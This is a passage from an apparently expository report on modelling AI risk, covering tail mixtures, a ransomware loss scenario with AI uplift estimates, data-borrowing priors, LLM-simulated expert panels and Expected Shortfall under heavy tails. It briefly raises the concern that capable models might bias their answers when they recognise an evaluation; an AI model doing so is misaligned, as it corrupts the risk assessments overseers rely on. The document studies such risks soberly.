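The two components are equally likely at an error of about 44, and the forecaster's error exceeds that only about once in 100,000 runs. Perrier treats each day as one run, so that is about once in 270 years. Over any shorter period, nearly all the large errors come from the component meant to represent normal operation.

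The comparison with the old method is even more lopsided. The old forecaster's errors exceed 44 about 1,700 times in a million runs, and the AI's do so about 10 times. The AI is riskier only for errors above about 74, which it makes about once in 2.8 million runs. Its failures are also always positive, so it never makes a drastic negative error. The choice of parameters would lead a firm that relied on this stand-in to conclude that the AI forecaster was safer at every error size the firm could care about.

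Perhaps the lognormal was meant to give multiples of the ordinary standard deviation. If so, the modeller should multiply each failure by 10, which raises the average failure to about 37. The crossover then falls to an error of about 22.5, which the forecaster exceeds about once in 42 runs. This rate is much closer to what someone would expect on hearing that 2% of forecasts go badly wrong.

The same check works for any mixture. It compares (1 − ε) × Pr(ordinary outcome > x) with ε × Pr(failure > x) over a range of sizes x. Both curves need to be plotted on a logarithmic scale, because on an ordinary scale they look like zero where they matter. If the curves cross at a size that nobody would call extreme, or at a frequency far below ε, the parameters don't match the expert's account. In the picking example with 30-minute delays, the curves cross at about 15 minutes, which one run in 25 exceeds,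 so this tail passes the check. Plotting the old process on the same chart also helps, since the firm usually wants that comparison.

Knowing which family a distribution belongs to does not replace this check. For AI delivery, Perrier uses a lognormal for ordinary times and a Weibull for failures. In the mathematical limit this is backwards, because a lognormal tail is eventually heavier than any Weibull tail. But if the failures follow a Weibull with shape 1 and an average of 20 time units, against about 2.4 for ordinary deliveries, they dominate from about 5 units to more than 3,000, by which point the probabilities are too small to matter. A Weibull can therefore give a good tail here, even though the forecaster's lognormal gives a useless one despite coming from a family that is heavier than the normal.

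Perrier also suggests filling in missing parameters by asking a large language model for made-up outcomes and fitting the distribution to them. His sample prompt asks for five daily errors from a forecaster that is "accurate most of the time but occasionally produces large outliers". This can't supply the missing evidence, because the prompt already assumes what the sample is supposed to test. If large outliers occur 2% of the time, five random draws would include none in 90% of cases. If the model includes one anyway to match the prompt, the sample would suggest a failure rate of 20%.

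### Multiplying a baseline

Murray and colleagues intend their method for cyberattacks, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems, although they have tested it mostly on cyberattacks. It has six steps: choose the scenarios, break each one into factors, estimate each factor as it would be without AI, choose measurements of AI capability, ask experts how each level of capability would change the factors, and combine the answers by simulation. The method is easiest to follow through one of the nine cyberattack scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

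In this scenario, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a web application. The group copies the company's data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom. The expected annual loss across all such groups is a product of four factors:

number of groups × attempts per group per year × probability of success × damage per success.

The probability of success is itself a product of probabilities, one for each stage the attackers must get through: gaining access, running their software, obtaining higher privileges, moving through the network, and so on. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.

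The baseline comes from police reports, industry surveys and past cases, but these records seldom contain the number the model needs. To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 affiliates, the gangs that carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. They assume that 200 of these are groups of the right size, that 40% of those attack companies of this size, that 40% of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of what is left get in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. Their three rough estimates of a group's attempts per year are 150 based on its working capacity, 350 based on its past successes, and 400 based on the income it would need to stay motivated. They settle on 200.

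The ransom figure contains a small lookalike of its own, because Murray and colleagues use the skew of ransom demands in one survey to estimate the mean payment in another. A 2025 survey put the average payment for companies with revenues of $10 million to $50 million at $106,000, which they treat as a median. They want a mean, which large payments pull upwards. An earlier survey had found a mean demand of $1.7 million and a median of $330,000, so they multiply $106,000 by the ratio of mean to median and get about $550,000. About 30% of victims pay, so the expected ransom is $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery costs another $650,000.

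With a 6.4% chance of success, the baseline comes to about $102 million a year:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million.

A baseline built from past crime can be checked against other records of past crime. The model implies that these ten groups, with 100 people in total, collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaled up to the estimated 3,000 people in the trade, that would be $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that a blockchain analysis firm reported for all ransom payments in 2024. This is a loose check, since the 3,000 is also an estimate. In a separate test, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities before showing them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. One expert is a small sample, but the result suggests that review can catch serious errors in a baseline.

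No comparable check exists for the effect of AI. Instead, the experts see tasks from two benchmarks, standard sets of test problems for AI systems. Cybench contains 40 hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. For each factor, an expert considers about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, the expert estimates what the factor's value would be if that task were the hardest one the AI could reliably solve. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between them. After a group discussion, all the experts give their estimates again.

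Some of these questions are strained. The two benchmarks measure technical skill, so they are weak evidence of how well a gang negotiates. Murray and colleagues still tie the size of the ransom to Cybench, reasoning that it includes cryptography problems and that better encryption might strengthen the gang's position. They concede that ransom size probably depends very little on either benchmark.

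### What AI adds to the cyber scenario

Nine human experts completed the whole process for this scenario, but the detailed uplift values that Murray and colleagues publish come from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering as five different cybersecurity experts. The table shows the best guesses, with 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets. "Late-2025 AI" means the best systems of October 2025, and "saturating AI" means a hypothetical system that can solve every task in both benchmarks. The success probabilities, expected ransoms and totals for AI come from multiplying the published best guesses, as in the baseline.

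| Factor | Baseline | Late-2025 AI | Saturating AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 ($0.3m–$1.5m) | $703,000 ($0.3m–$1.8m) | $761,000 ($0.4m–$1.5m) |
| Expected ransom | $165,000 | $211,000 | $186,000 |
| Annual loss, by multiplication | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

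(The baseline total is slightly above $102 million because the damage here is $815,000 rather than a rounded $0.8 million.)

On this calculation, late-2025 AI multiplies the expected loss by about 2.5 and a saturating AI by about 5.7. These totals come from multiplying several more modest increases together. With late-2025 AI, the number of groups rises by 20%, attempts by 8%, the chance of success by 71% and the damage by 12%.

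Murray and colleagues' baseline is not comparable with the results of their own simulation, which appear to give a very different answer. The baseline multiplies best guesses, while the simulation's figures are the peaks of distributions. Its most likely annual loss is $103 million with late-2025 AI, almost exactly the baseline, and $196 million with a saturating AI. When someone multiplies a dozen uncertain factors, a low value for any one of them reduces the product, so the product's most likely value can be far below the product of the most likely values. For example, the simulated probability of success with late-2025 AI peaks at only 1.6%, although the best guesses for the individual stages multiply to 11%. Comparing that 1.6% with the baseline of 6.4% would wrongly suggest that AI makes criminals less likely to succeed.

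Neither calculation gives the mean, which is what an insurer would want. Murray and colleagues themselves call combining best guesses in this way statistically unsound, and instead measure uplift as the ratio between the simulated means with and without AI. The multiplication in the table does, however, treat all three columns the same way.

The uncertainty is much larger than the estimated effect. With late-2025 AI, the simulated annual loss runs from $8.8 million at the 5th percentile to $1.75 billion at the 95th, a factor of about 200. Even that range reflects only the language model's answers in its five roles. The human experts estimated a much larger increase from AI, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The language model and the experts roughly agreed on probabilities, which can't exceed 100%, but the model's estimates of quantities such as the number of groups were up to 70%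 lower. The human estimates had problems too. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline for the same factor, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI capability.

The width of an expert's range can also make risk appear to change. In two of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk fell when attackers gained access to late-2025 AI. The language model sometimes generated arguments that AI tools would hinder a skilled attacker, but Murray and colleagues found a second cause, which was that its ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. For quantities, they use a distribution with a minimum a, a most likely value m, a maximum b and a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6. Suppose the baseline's most likely number of groups is 10, with limits of 0 and 60, so the mean is 16.7. If an estimator thinks AI will raise the most likely number to 12, but gives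 limits of 8 and 20, the mean is 12.7. The mean falls by 24% even though the best guess rises by 20%. To prevent this, the modeller could ask for the ratio between the value with AI and the value without it, and multiply the baseline's whole range by that ratio.

### What each method leaves to judgment

The tail adjustment borrows the shape of ordinary outcomes and uses judgment for the extreme ones, while multiplying a baseline borrows rates and costs and uses judgment to estimate how much AI changes them. In practice, the baseline also requires judgment, as the chain from 700 affiliates to ten groups shows, but the method divides that judgment into many small claims that a specialist can dispute one at a time. Someone who doubts that 40% of groups both steal and encrypt data can change that number and see how the total changes. Perrier's method uses a few numbers to cover everything that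 could go badly wrong, so an expert who thinks 2% is too high has no component estimates to dispute.

However, multiplication can't produce a kind of loss missing from the baseline. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If no amateur attempts this today, the baseline is zero attackers, and any multiple of zero is zero. They recognise that such attacks need a different approach. The mixture avoids this problem because ε adds failures whether or not the old process had them.

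The two methods also produce different kinds of distribution. Perrier's shows how outcomes vary from one run to the next when the parameters are fixed, whereas all the variation in Murray and colleagues' comes from the experts' uncertainty about the parameters. The $1.75 billion in the ransomware scenario is therefore a level that the average annual loss has a 5% chance of exceeding, according to the simulated experts. It is not a 95% VaR, which is the loss that the world would exceed in one year out of twenty. Losses in a bad year could be far higher than the average. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk when losses have fat tails, and recommend modelling the tail separately.

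The warehouse can use both methods. Its human pickers make 0.1 mistakes per run at $500 each, so the baseline is $50 per run. Suppose engineers expect the robot to make half as many mistakes, but expect each one to affect three times as many items before anyone notices. The multipliers are 0.5 and 3, and the ordinary loss becomes $75. The human record contains no ruined aisles, so the firm adds those through the mixture. With ε at 2% and a cost of $10,000, the average loss per run is

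0.98 × $75 + 0.02 × $10,000 = $273.50.

The firm can then account for its uncertainty about the parameters by running the simulation in two layers. The outer layer draws a value of ε from the range the experts find plausible, and the inner layer simulates runs with that value. If ε is 0.5%, the rate from the older robotic pickers, the average loss falls to about $125. Doubling the ordinary loss from $75 to $150, which would mean the engineers were badly wrong about the robot's everyday mistakes, would raise either figure by only about $75.

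## Updating the stand-in as AI data arrive

The robot produces data from its first day, and the firm has to decide how quickly those data should replace the borrowed record. This is easy for ordinary picking times, since a few hundred runs are plenty. Extreme failures are harder because the firm might see three of them in the first few months and have to weigh them against ten thousand runs of someone else's machines.

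### Refitting the distribution

Besides the tail adjustment, Perrier proposes a second method, which starts by assuming that the AI changes nothing.

1. Take the distribution that fits the old process. His example is a Weibull, for which Pr(T > t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k), with a shape k and a scale λ.
2. Use the same k and λ for the AI, perhaps with minor adjustments.
3. As the AI's own times x₁, …, xₙ come in, estimate k and λ again. Maximum likelihood picks the values that make those times most probable, which means maximising the product f(x₁) × f(x₂) × … × f(xₙ), where f is the Weibull density. A Bayesian update instead starts from a prior distribution over k and λ and revises it in light of the data.
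4. Check whether a Weibull still fits, using a goodness-of-fit test such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov or Anderson–Darling.
5. If the fit is repeatedly poor, switch to a heavier-tailed family or a mixture.

The choice of method in the third step determines whether the borrowed record still counts after an update. The maximum-likelihood formula contains only the AI's times, so the borrowed record drops out the first time the firm refits, even if the robot has made only 20 picks. If those picks all went well, the new fit reflects 20 good picks and none of the years of earlier records. A Bayesian update keeps the old record in the calculation, but someone has to decide how much weight to give it.

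### What a fit test misses

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap, across all times t, between the share of observed picks that took no longer than t and the share that the stand-in predicts. If the modeller fixed the stand-in before seeing the data, chance alone produces a gap above about 1.36/√n only 5% of the time.

Suppose the stand-in describes the robot's ordinary picks perfectly but leaves out the extreme delays on 2% of runs. Those delays affect only 2% of the observations, so they can't open a gap wider than 0.02. The threshold doesn't fall to that level until

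n = (1.36 / 0.02)² ≈ 4,600 runs,

and below that number nobody can rely on the test to notice the failures. After 500 runs the threshold is 0.061, three times the largest gap the failures can cause. If the robot fails on 0.6% of runs, the firm needs about 51,000.

Anyone who reads the log will see the problem much sooner. If ordinary picks follow the Gamma distribution with shape 8 and scale 1 from Perrier's example, about one in two million should last more than 30 minutes. If a robot fails on 2% of picks and each failure adds a delay of at least half an hour, about ten picks in 500 will last that long. The simplest tail test is therefore to set a limit in advance and count the picks beyond it. The Anderson–Darling test also works well, because it divides the squared gap between the observed and stand-in cumulative probabilities by F(1 − F), where F is the stand-in's cumulative probability.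 That product is close to zero in the tails, so even a small gap there adds a lot to the statistic. With these 500 picks the statistic averages about 6, against a 5% threshold of about 2.5. The firm should choose Anderson–Darling for this purpose, although Perrier mentions the two tests as if either would do.

Refitting before testing changes the result. A Weibull fitted to the ordinary picks alone has a shape of about 3. Adding ten typical extreme delays to 490 ordinary picks lowers the maximum-likelihood estimate of the shape to about 1.5. The new curve puts 30% of picks under five minutes, when only 13% are. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test will reject this fit because of the short picks, even though nothing is wrong with them. An analyst in a hurry may then delete the ten long delays as outliers and refit. That curve will probably pass, but the model will no longer include the failures.

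No test can respond to a failure that hasn't happened yet, and the first few failures provide more information about how often failures occur than about how large they can be. With m extreme failures, the standard error of an estimated tail index a is roughly a/√m, which is almost 60% of a with three failures and falls to 10% only with about 100. The firm will therefore be revising ε long before it can usefully estimate the shape of the tail.

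### How much should an old run count?

In an invented example, the firm obtains the record of another warehouse, whose older robots had 5 extreme failures in 10,000 runs (0.05%). The firm's own robot has had 3 in its first 500 runs (0.6%). Its true rate could be close to either figure.

Actuaries have dealt with this for about a century under the name of credibility theory. They take a weighted average:

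estimate = Z × (own rate) + (1 − Z) × (borrowed rate), with Z = n / (n + K),

where n is the number of the firm's own runs. In the version that Hans Bühlmann published in 1967, K is the variance of a single run's outcome divided by the variance of the true rate from one system to another. If systems hardly differ, K is large and the borrowed rate dominates. If they differ a lot, the firm's own record takes over quickly.

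The power prior, which the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen set out in 2000, does something similar for any model with a likelihood. It raises the likelihood of the source data to a power w between 0 and 1:

π(θ | D₀, w) ∝ L(θ | D₀)^w × π₀(θ).

Here θ is the unknown failure rate, D₀ is the source data, L is its likelihood and π₀ is the prior that the modeller would have used without the source. For the other warehouse, L is θ⁵(1 − θ)⁹⁹⁹⁵. Raising it to the power w multiplies both exponents by w, so the source counts as 5w failures in 10,000w runs. If π₀ adds next to nothing, the combined estimate is

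(3 + 5w) / (500 + 10,000w).

The table also shows the 95% Expected Shortfall per run, assuming that each disaster costs $10,000 and that a tenth of the other runs contain an ordinary mistake costing $500.

| Borrowing weight w | The source counts as | Estimated failure rate | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 0.60% | $1,640 |
| 0.01 | 100 runs | 0.51% | $1,470 |
| 0.05 | 500 runs | 0.33% | $1,120 |
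| 0.2 | 2,000 runs | 0.16% | $800 |
| 1 | 10,000 runs | 0.08% | $640 |

Full weight on the borrowed data lets 10,000 runs by different machines far outweigh three failures by the firm's own machine, even though using all the data seems respectable. The firm should choose the weight, w, before it sees those failures. If it waits, a manager can adjust w to get any rate from 0.08% to 0.6%, and few people will question the choice.

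The best basis for w is how much similar systems have differed in the past. If failure rates at several earlier installations averaged 0.05% with a standard deviation of 0.1% (after removing the part due to chance), then

K = 0.0005 / 0.001² = 500.

The whole source record then counts as 500 runs, so w is 500/10,000 = 0.05, and Z after the robot's first 500 runs is one half. Medical statisticians use the same reasoning to borrow placebo data from earlier trials. *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) describes a trial of secukinumab that drew on eight earlier trials with 179 placebo patients. The resulting prior, Beta(11, 32), counts as 43 patients, about a quarter of the 179.

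A firm with a single source can't measure any spread, so it has to choose w by judgment. It can ask an engineer how many of the robot's own runs she would trade for the entire source record. If she says 500, she has chosen w = 0.05.

### When the two records disagree

Before combining the records, the firm should check whether the source could plausibly have produced what the robot did. At exactly 0.05%, the chance of three or more failures in 500 runs is about 0.002. The source rate is itself uncertain, since it rests on five failures, and allowing for that raises the chance to about 0.003. So either something very unlikely happened or the robot fails more often than the other warehouse's machines. (Three failures are also too few for the 2% that Perrier hypothesised for his picking robot, which would give about ten.)

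Passing this check would have been weak evidence that the borrowed rate fit the robot. Two or more failures in 500 runs would be suspicious, because the source record gives them a chance of only about 3%. But a robot that fails four times as often as the source would produce two or more failures only 26% of the time. Most of the time the firm would see one failure or none, find no conflict, and keep borrowing a rate that is a quarter of the true one.

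One way to prepare for disagreement is a robust mixture prior, which Heinz Schmidli and colleagues proposed in 2014 for clinical trials. In the notation of *hdbayes* (2025), a software package for this kind of borrowing, it combines a prior built from the source with a vague one:

π(θ) = γ × π_source(θ) + (1 − γ) × π_vague(θ).

The modeller chooses γ, the probability that the source is relevant, before seeing the data, then updates it according to how well each part of the prior predicted them. In the secukinumab example, suppose four of six placebo patients respond. The historical prior gives that result a probability of 0.043, and a uniform prior gives it 0.143. If both priors start with a weight of 50%, the weight on the historical prior falls to 23%. With the historical prior alone, the estimated response rate would have been 31%, although two thirds of the patients responded.

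Applying this recipe to the warehouse gives a bad result. The source record assigns exactly three failures a probability of about 0.3%. Under a uniform prior, which is the vague part here, every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so each count from 0 to 500 failures has a probability of 1/501, or 0.2%. The source predicted the result poorly but still better than the uniform prior, so its weight rises from 50% to 60%, and the firm trusts the other warehouse more than before. If the vague part covers only rates from 0 to 5%, it assigns three failures a probability of about 4%, and the weight on the source drops to 7%. The estimated failure rate is 0.37% with the full range and 0.75% with the narrower one. For rare events, the vague part should cover only rates that somebody would take seriously.

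Other methods let the data set the weight more directly. The method in *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) adds just enough of the vague part that the observed result no longer counts as a conflict. This rule is sensible if the source is basically sound, but it treats the source as relevant once the conflict is gone. *WOW* (2025), which develops another way to set the weight, warns that adaptive methods can still borrow far too much when the records disagree. These methods also have settings that the firm must still fix in advance, such as the size of difference that matters.

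Dropping the source altogether has a cost too. Three failures in 500 runs are compatible with any rate from about 0.12% to 1.7% (the 95% interval), so the robot's own record is still a poor guide. A reasonable rule, written down before the robot starts, might have these parts:

- Investigate when the result has less than a 5% chance under the source record. The other warehouse may have counted only failures that stopped the line, for example.
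- Stop using the source for frequency if the chance is below 1% and engineers trace a failure to a cause that the older robots couldn't have had.
- Keep using its costs if they still look right.
- Retire the source once removing it no longer changes any decision. At w = 0.05 it makes up less than 5% of the combined record after the robot's first 10,000 runs.

The firm should be slower to drop a source when the robot looks better than expected, because a few hundred runs without a failure put only a loose upper limit on the failure rate.

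### Data from a language model

Real AI failures arrive slowly, but a language model can quickly describe many hypothetical ones. Perrier would use these invented outcomes both to fill in missing parameters and as "pseudo-observations" for checking the stand-in. The modeller compares the lookalike distribution with these pseudo-observations using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and adjusts the parameters if the gap is too large.

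A match between the language model's sample and the stand-in is very weak evidence that the stand-in is accurate, because the modeller's prompt already describes the rare outliers that the stand-in assumes. The match mostly shows that the language model can follow a description.

Treating the sample as data also gives it far too much weight. Suppose the firm adds 10,000 generated runs, 2% of them failures, to the robot's real record of 3 failures in 500 runs. The estimated failure rate becomes (3 + 200)/(500 + 10,000), or 1.9%. The three real failures barely affect this estimate, and the firm could generate another thousand runs for a few cents.

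Generating more samples from a language model doesn't help, because the samples share most of their errors. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked two language models to guess how strongly each feature in a data set, such as the characteristics of a house, affects the outcome, and used the guesses as priors in small statistical models. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated draws, paraphrased prompts and models from different companies, and the average of 20 draws was no more accurate than one. By the standard formula for averages, 20 estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.95 are about as informative as 20/(1 + 19 × 0.95) ≈ 1.05 independent ones. A modeller who treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty, and will understate it more with each estimate added.

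The single guess can still help. In Zou and Liu's tests, it clearly improved predictions on one of four benchmarks, where the average error was 5.8% lower than with the best conventional prior. It helped marginally on two and made predictions worse on the fourth, at least by average error. On 18 further problems, it helped on six and hurt on four. When Zou and Liu hid the names of the features, one of the models returned the same uninformative default every time, so any useful information in its guesses had come from recognising the subject. They also tested two safeguards against bad guesses. An all-or-nothing gate let through a harmful prior, while a mixture that weighted the guess by the evidence was safer. These guesses were about ordinary relationships in data, and there is no obvious reason to expect a model to do better on rare failures of a new machine.

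The firm could reasonably give the model its maintenance logs and incident reports, ask for one estimate of the failure rate, and count that estimate as a small number of runs. If the estimate is 0.2% and the firm counts it as 50 runs, the robot's estimated failure rate falls from 0.60% to 0.56%.

### The case for simulated experts

A stronger version of the idea uses language models as a panel of experts who estimate one quantity at a time from evidence the modeller supplies. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) makes the best case for it so far. It adapts the Delphi method, in which experts independently give estimates and reasons, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and then revise. In this version, a language model plays five experts with different backgrounds, as well as the mediator.

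Lorenz and Fritz tested the accuracy of panel estimates on three cybersecurity benchmarks for which AI agents' success rates are public. They hid one agent's result and asked a panel to estimate it from the others. For panels using two leading models of 2025, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true rates ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other results. When the names of the agents and benchmarks were withheld, the estimates on two of the three benchmarks correlated negatively with the true rates. The panels were therefore using what they knew about the agents, not just interpolating between numbers.

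They also reproduced an earlier study in which two panels of human specialists estimated how much AI would help someone develop malware. The two panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1's simulated panel differed from the first by only 5.0. Since human specialists can disagree this much among themselves, disagreement with them is a weak reason to dismiss simulated experts.

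Their method is also easy to inspect and repeat. In the ransomware scenario of Murray and colleagues, the simulated experts put the ransom far too low. Their written reasoning showed that this happened because four of the five had started from the average over all victims, including the 70% who pay nothing, when the question was about the amount paid by those who do pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. (Fritz is also an author of the ransomware study.) In a study of sea-level rise, Lorenz and Fritz added observations from after the original panel had met, an update that would have taken months with human experts. GPT-5.1's estimates fell by 11 to 28%.

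The simulated experts' plausible ranges were the weak point, containing the true value in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz advise against reading them as confidence intervals. A panel of five simulated experts also doesn't provide five independent opinions. Different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points at first and by 0.5 after they had seen the summary. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points, and the summary hardly changed that, so adding a second model gives more variety than adding a sixth persona.

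Murray and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared simulated experts with human ones. The two groups' probabilities were within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts varied less among themselves, and the human answers implied a much more skewed distribution of total losses, with a heavier tail. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would help attackers less. The humans may have been too pessimistic, since nobody knows the true figures. But replacing them with the cheaper simulated panel would shrink the tail, which is the part of the distribution that matters most to an insurer.

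Recalibration can fix some overconfidence. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports that ranges from language models contain the truth much less often than they should, and that asking the models to reason for longer does not consistently help. Conformal prediction does help, by widening the ranges according to how far off the models were on questions with known answers. Hardly any questions about extreme AI failures have known answers, so a modeller would have to calibrate on ordinary questions and hope that the correction also works for extreme ones.

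Asking AI about the risks of AI is also a problem. Jackson and colleagues point out that the estimator and the system under assessment share the same kind of architecture, and worry that more capable models might bias their answers if they recognise an evaluation. They don't think this rules out simulated experts, and the evidence here doesn't either, provided that people check the answers and set the tail of the distribution themselves.

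### When each release is a new machine

All of these updates assume that the robot stays the same from run to run. If the supplier replaces the vision model every month, the first 500 runs come from a system that is no longer in use. Perrier acknowledges that rapidly evolving data will be a challenge and suggests online learning as future work, but his refitting formula gives last year's picks the same weight as this morning's.

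The natural solution is to treat each old version as a source and each new one as a target, and discount the older data at every release. This limits how much data the firm can accumulate. Suppose the robot makes 500 runs between releases and the firm halves the weight of all older runs each time. The past then counts as 250 + 125 + 62.5 + … runs, which never exceeds 500. Even with 500 new runs from the current version, the firm never has the equivalent of more than 1,000. It would need about 6,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that happens on 0.05% of runs. To reach that number, it would have to keep about 92% of the old data's weight at each release, and few suppliers could promise that a new model behaves so much like the last.

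Splitting the record by cause lets the firm keep more of it. Suppose one of the three failures in 500 earlier runs came from the gripper and two from the vision model, and a release changes only the vision model. The gripper's record carries over in full, while the vision record gets a weight of 0.25. If the new version then makes 200 runs without a failure, the estimated failure rate is 1/700 for the gripper and 0.5/325 for the vision model, for a total of about 0.30%. Pooling everything would give 0.43%, and starting afresh would give zero. The method requires engineers to find the cause of every failure and logs to record which version was running. It can also miss cases where a new vision model makes the old gripper fail in new ways.

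Where AI capability drives the risk, a modeller can instead tie the estimate to a test that is easy to repeat. This is partly why Murray and colleagues ask their experts how each factor depends on benchmark performance. When a new model comes out, someone runs the benchmark and reads off the corresponding risk without consulting the experts again. This works only while the benchmark can distinguish between models. Once a model solves every task, a better one gets the same risk estimate. The relationship between benchmark performance and risk can also go out of date. The participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop noted that attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month, so a model of one typical attack may not describe even a single year. A modeller can build such changes into the model, which adds parameters that nobody can measure, or replace the model often. The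 participants doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep up.

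## How the assumed tail sets the tail-risk estimate

For a long time, the firm has too few robot failures to estimate the tail index a reliably, so it has to assume a value. A small change in that value can make the Expected Shortfall (ES) at a strict level several times larger or smaller.

### From the tail index to Expected Shortfall

Suppose an extreme delay follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of m minutes, so the probability that it lasts longer than x is (m/x)^a. Let v be the Value at Risk (VaR) at some level. Among the delays longer than v, the share that also exceed a larger time x is

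(m/x)^a / (m/v)^a = (v/x)^a.

The minimum m has cancelled out, so the delays beyond v follow a Pareto distribution with the same index, starting at v. Every one of them lasts at least v minutes. The average extra time is the area under the curve (v/x)^a from v to infinity, which is v/(a − 1) if a is greater than 1. Therefore

ES = v + v/(a − 1) = VaR × a/(a − 1).

ES is 1.5 times VaR at a = 3, twice VaR at a = 2, and six times VaR at a = 1.2. For the robot's ordinary picks, which follow a Gamma distribution, the 99.9% VaR is 19.6 minutes and the ES is 21.1, only 7% more.

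The ratio a/(a − 1) is exact for a Pareto distribution, and other power-law tails approach it at stricter levels. For the generalised Pareto that Perrier suggests, with scale σ and shape ξ = 1/a, the formula is ES = (VaR + σ)/(1 − ξ). As VaR grows, σ matters less, and ES/VaR approaches 1/(1 − ξ), which equals a/(a − 1). *Relative Bound and Asymptotic Comparison of Expectile with Respect to Expected Shortfall* (2019) gives the same limit for every distribution whose tail eventually behaves like a power law.

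As a approaches 1, the ratio grows without limit. At a = 1, delays between v and 2v add as much to the average as delays between 2v and 4v, or between 4v and 8v, and so on without end. The total is therefore infinite, and so is the mean of the whole distribution. VaR stays finite because it is a single quantile.

### The picking example at four tail indices

Suppose extreme delays happen on 2% of the robot's picks and last at least 20 minutes (rather than the 30 used earlier). Ordinary picks almost never last much longer than 20 minutes, so at the 99.9% level only the extreme delays matter. The VaR is the time x that one pick in a thousand exceeds:

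0.02 × (20/x)^a = 0.001, so x = 20 × 20^(1/a).

With a = 2, that is 20 × √20, or 89 minutes, and doubling it gives an ES of 179 minutes. The table repeats this calculation for other values of a, and its second column shows the engineer's answer that would imply each value.

| Tail index a | Share of hour-long delays that pass two hours | Mean | 99.9% VaR | 99.9% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 8.4 | 54 | 81 |
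| 2 | 25% | 8.6 | 89 | 179 |
| 1.5 | 35% | 9.0 | 147 | 442 |
| 1.2 | 44% | 10.2 | 243 | 1,457 |

ES rises by a factor of 18 from the top row to the bottom, because the lower index raises VaR by a factor of about 4.5 and the multiplier from 1.5 to 6. The mean rises by only 1.8 minutes because 2% of picks have extreme delays.

ES estimates soon become useless when a falls below 1.2. ES is about 3,350 minutes at a = 1.1 and 7,280 minutes at a = 1.05. At a = 1, ES is infinite, although VaR is only 400 minutes.

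Many of the records a modeller might borrow have tails this heavy. In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) collect published estimates of the tail index, including 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses, where six of eight business lines came out below 1. The default values in a standard Swiss solvency test for insurers range from 1 to 2 for most major damage losses. These figures are for monetary losses, and warehouse delays may well have a lighter tail. But a firm that borrowed its severity distribution from cyber losses and used the published index would have no finite ES to report.

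A simulation can hide this problem because it always produces a finite number, so an analyst who runs it once will see a plausible figure and no warning. Repeating it with 100 times as many simulated runs is an easy check. With a = 1 in the picking example, each such increase adds about 1,800 minutes to the typical estimate of ES.

When ES is infinite, the modeller can report another measure. *A multivariate piecing-together approach with an application to operational loss data* (2012) uses the median shortfall, which is the median of the losses beyond VaR. This is always finite, but for a 99.9% VaR it equals the 99.95% VaR, so, like any VaR, it ignores how large the losses beyond that point are.

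### What twenty failures can show

The usual way to estimate a from data comes from the statistician Bruce Hill. Hill (1975), in *A Simple General Approach to Inference About the Tail of a Distribution*, proposed using only the largest observations and assuming only the form of the tail, so the modeller needn't describe the ordinary outcomes at all. If k delays exceed a threshold u, the estimate is

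a ≈ k / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)].

The formula works because ln(x/u) has an average of 1/a in a Pareto tail. Suppose the robot's first five extreme delays last 22, 25, 30, 40 and 90 minutes. With u = 20, the logarithms add up to 2.92, so the estimate of a is 5/2.92 = 1.71, which implies a 99.9% ES of about 280 minutes. If the longest delay had lasted 180 minutes instead of 90, the estimate of a would be 1.38 and the ES would more than double, to about 630 minutes.

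Nobody knows exactly where the power-law tail begins, so the modeller must choose the number of largest observations to use, k. The standard aid is a Hill plot, which shows the estimate for each possible k. If the curve is flat over some range, the modeller uses that value. Chen and Wang suggest looking at roughly the largest 1% to 5% of the data, and describe a plot of wildfire-fighting costs in Alberta where the estimate levels off near 0.85. They also cite a plot of AT&T stock data that never levels off. Drees, de Haan and Resnick (2000), in *How to Make a Hill Plot*, found that a different way of plotting the estimates is more revealing unless the data come from an exact Pareto distribution.

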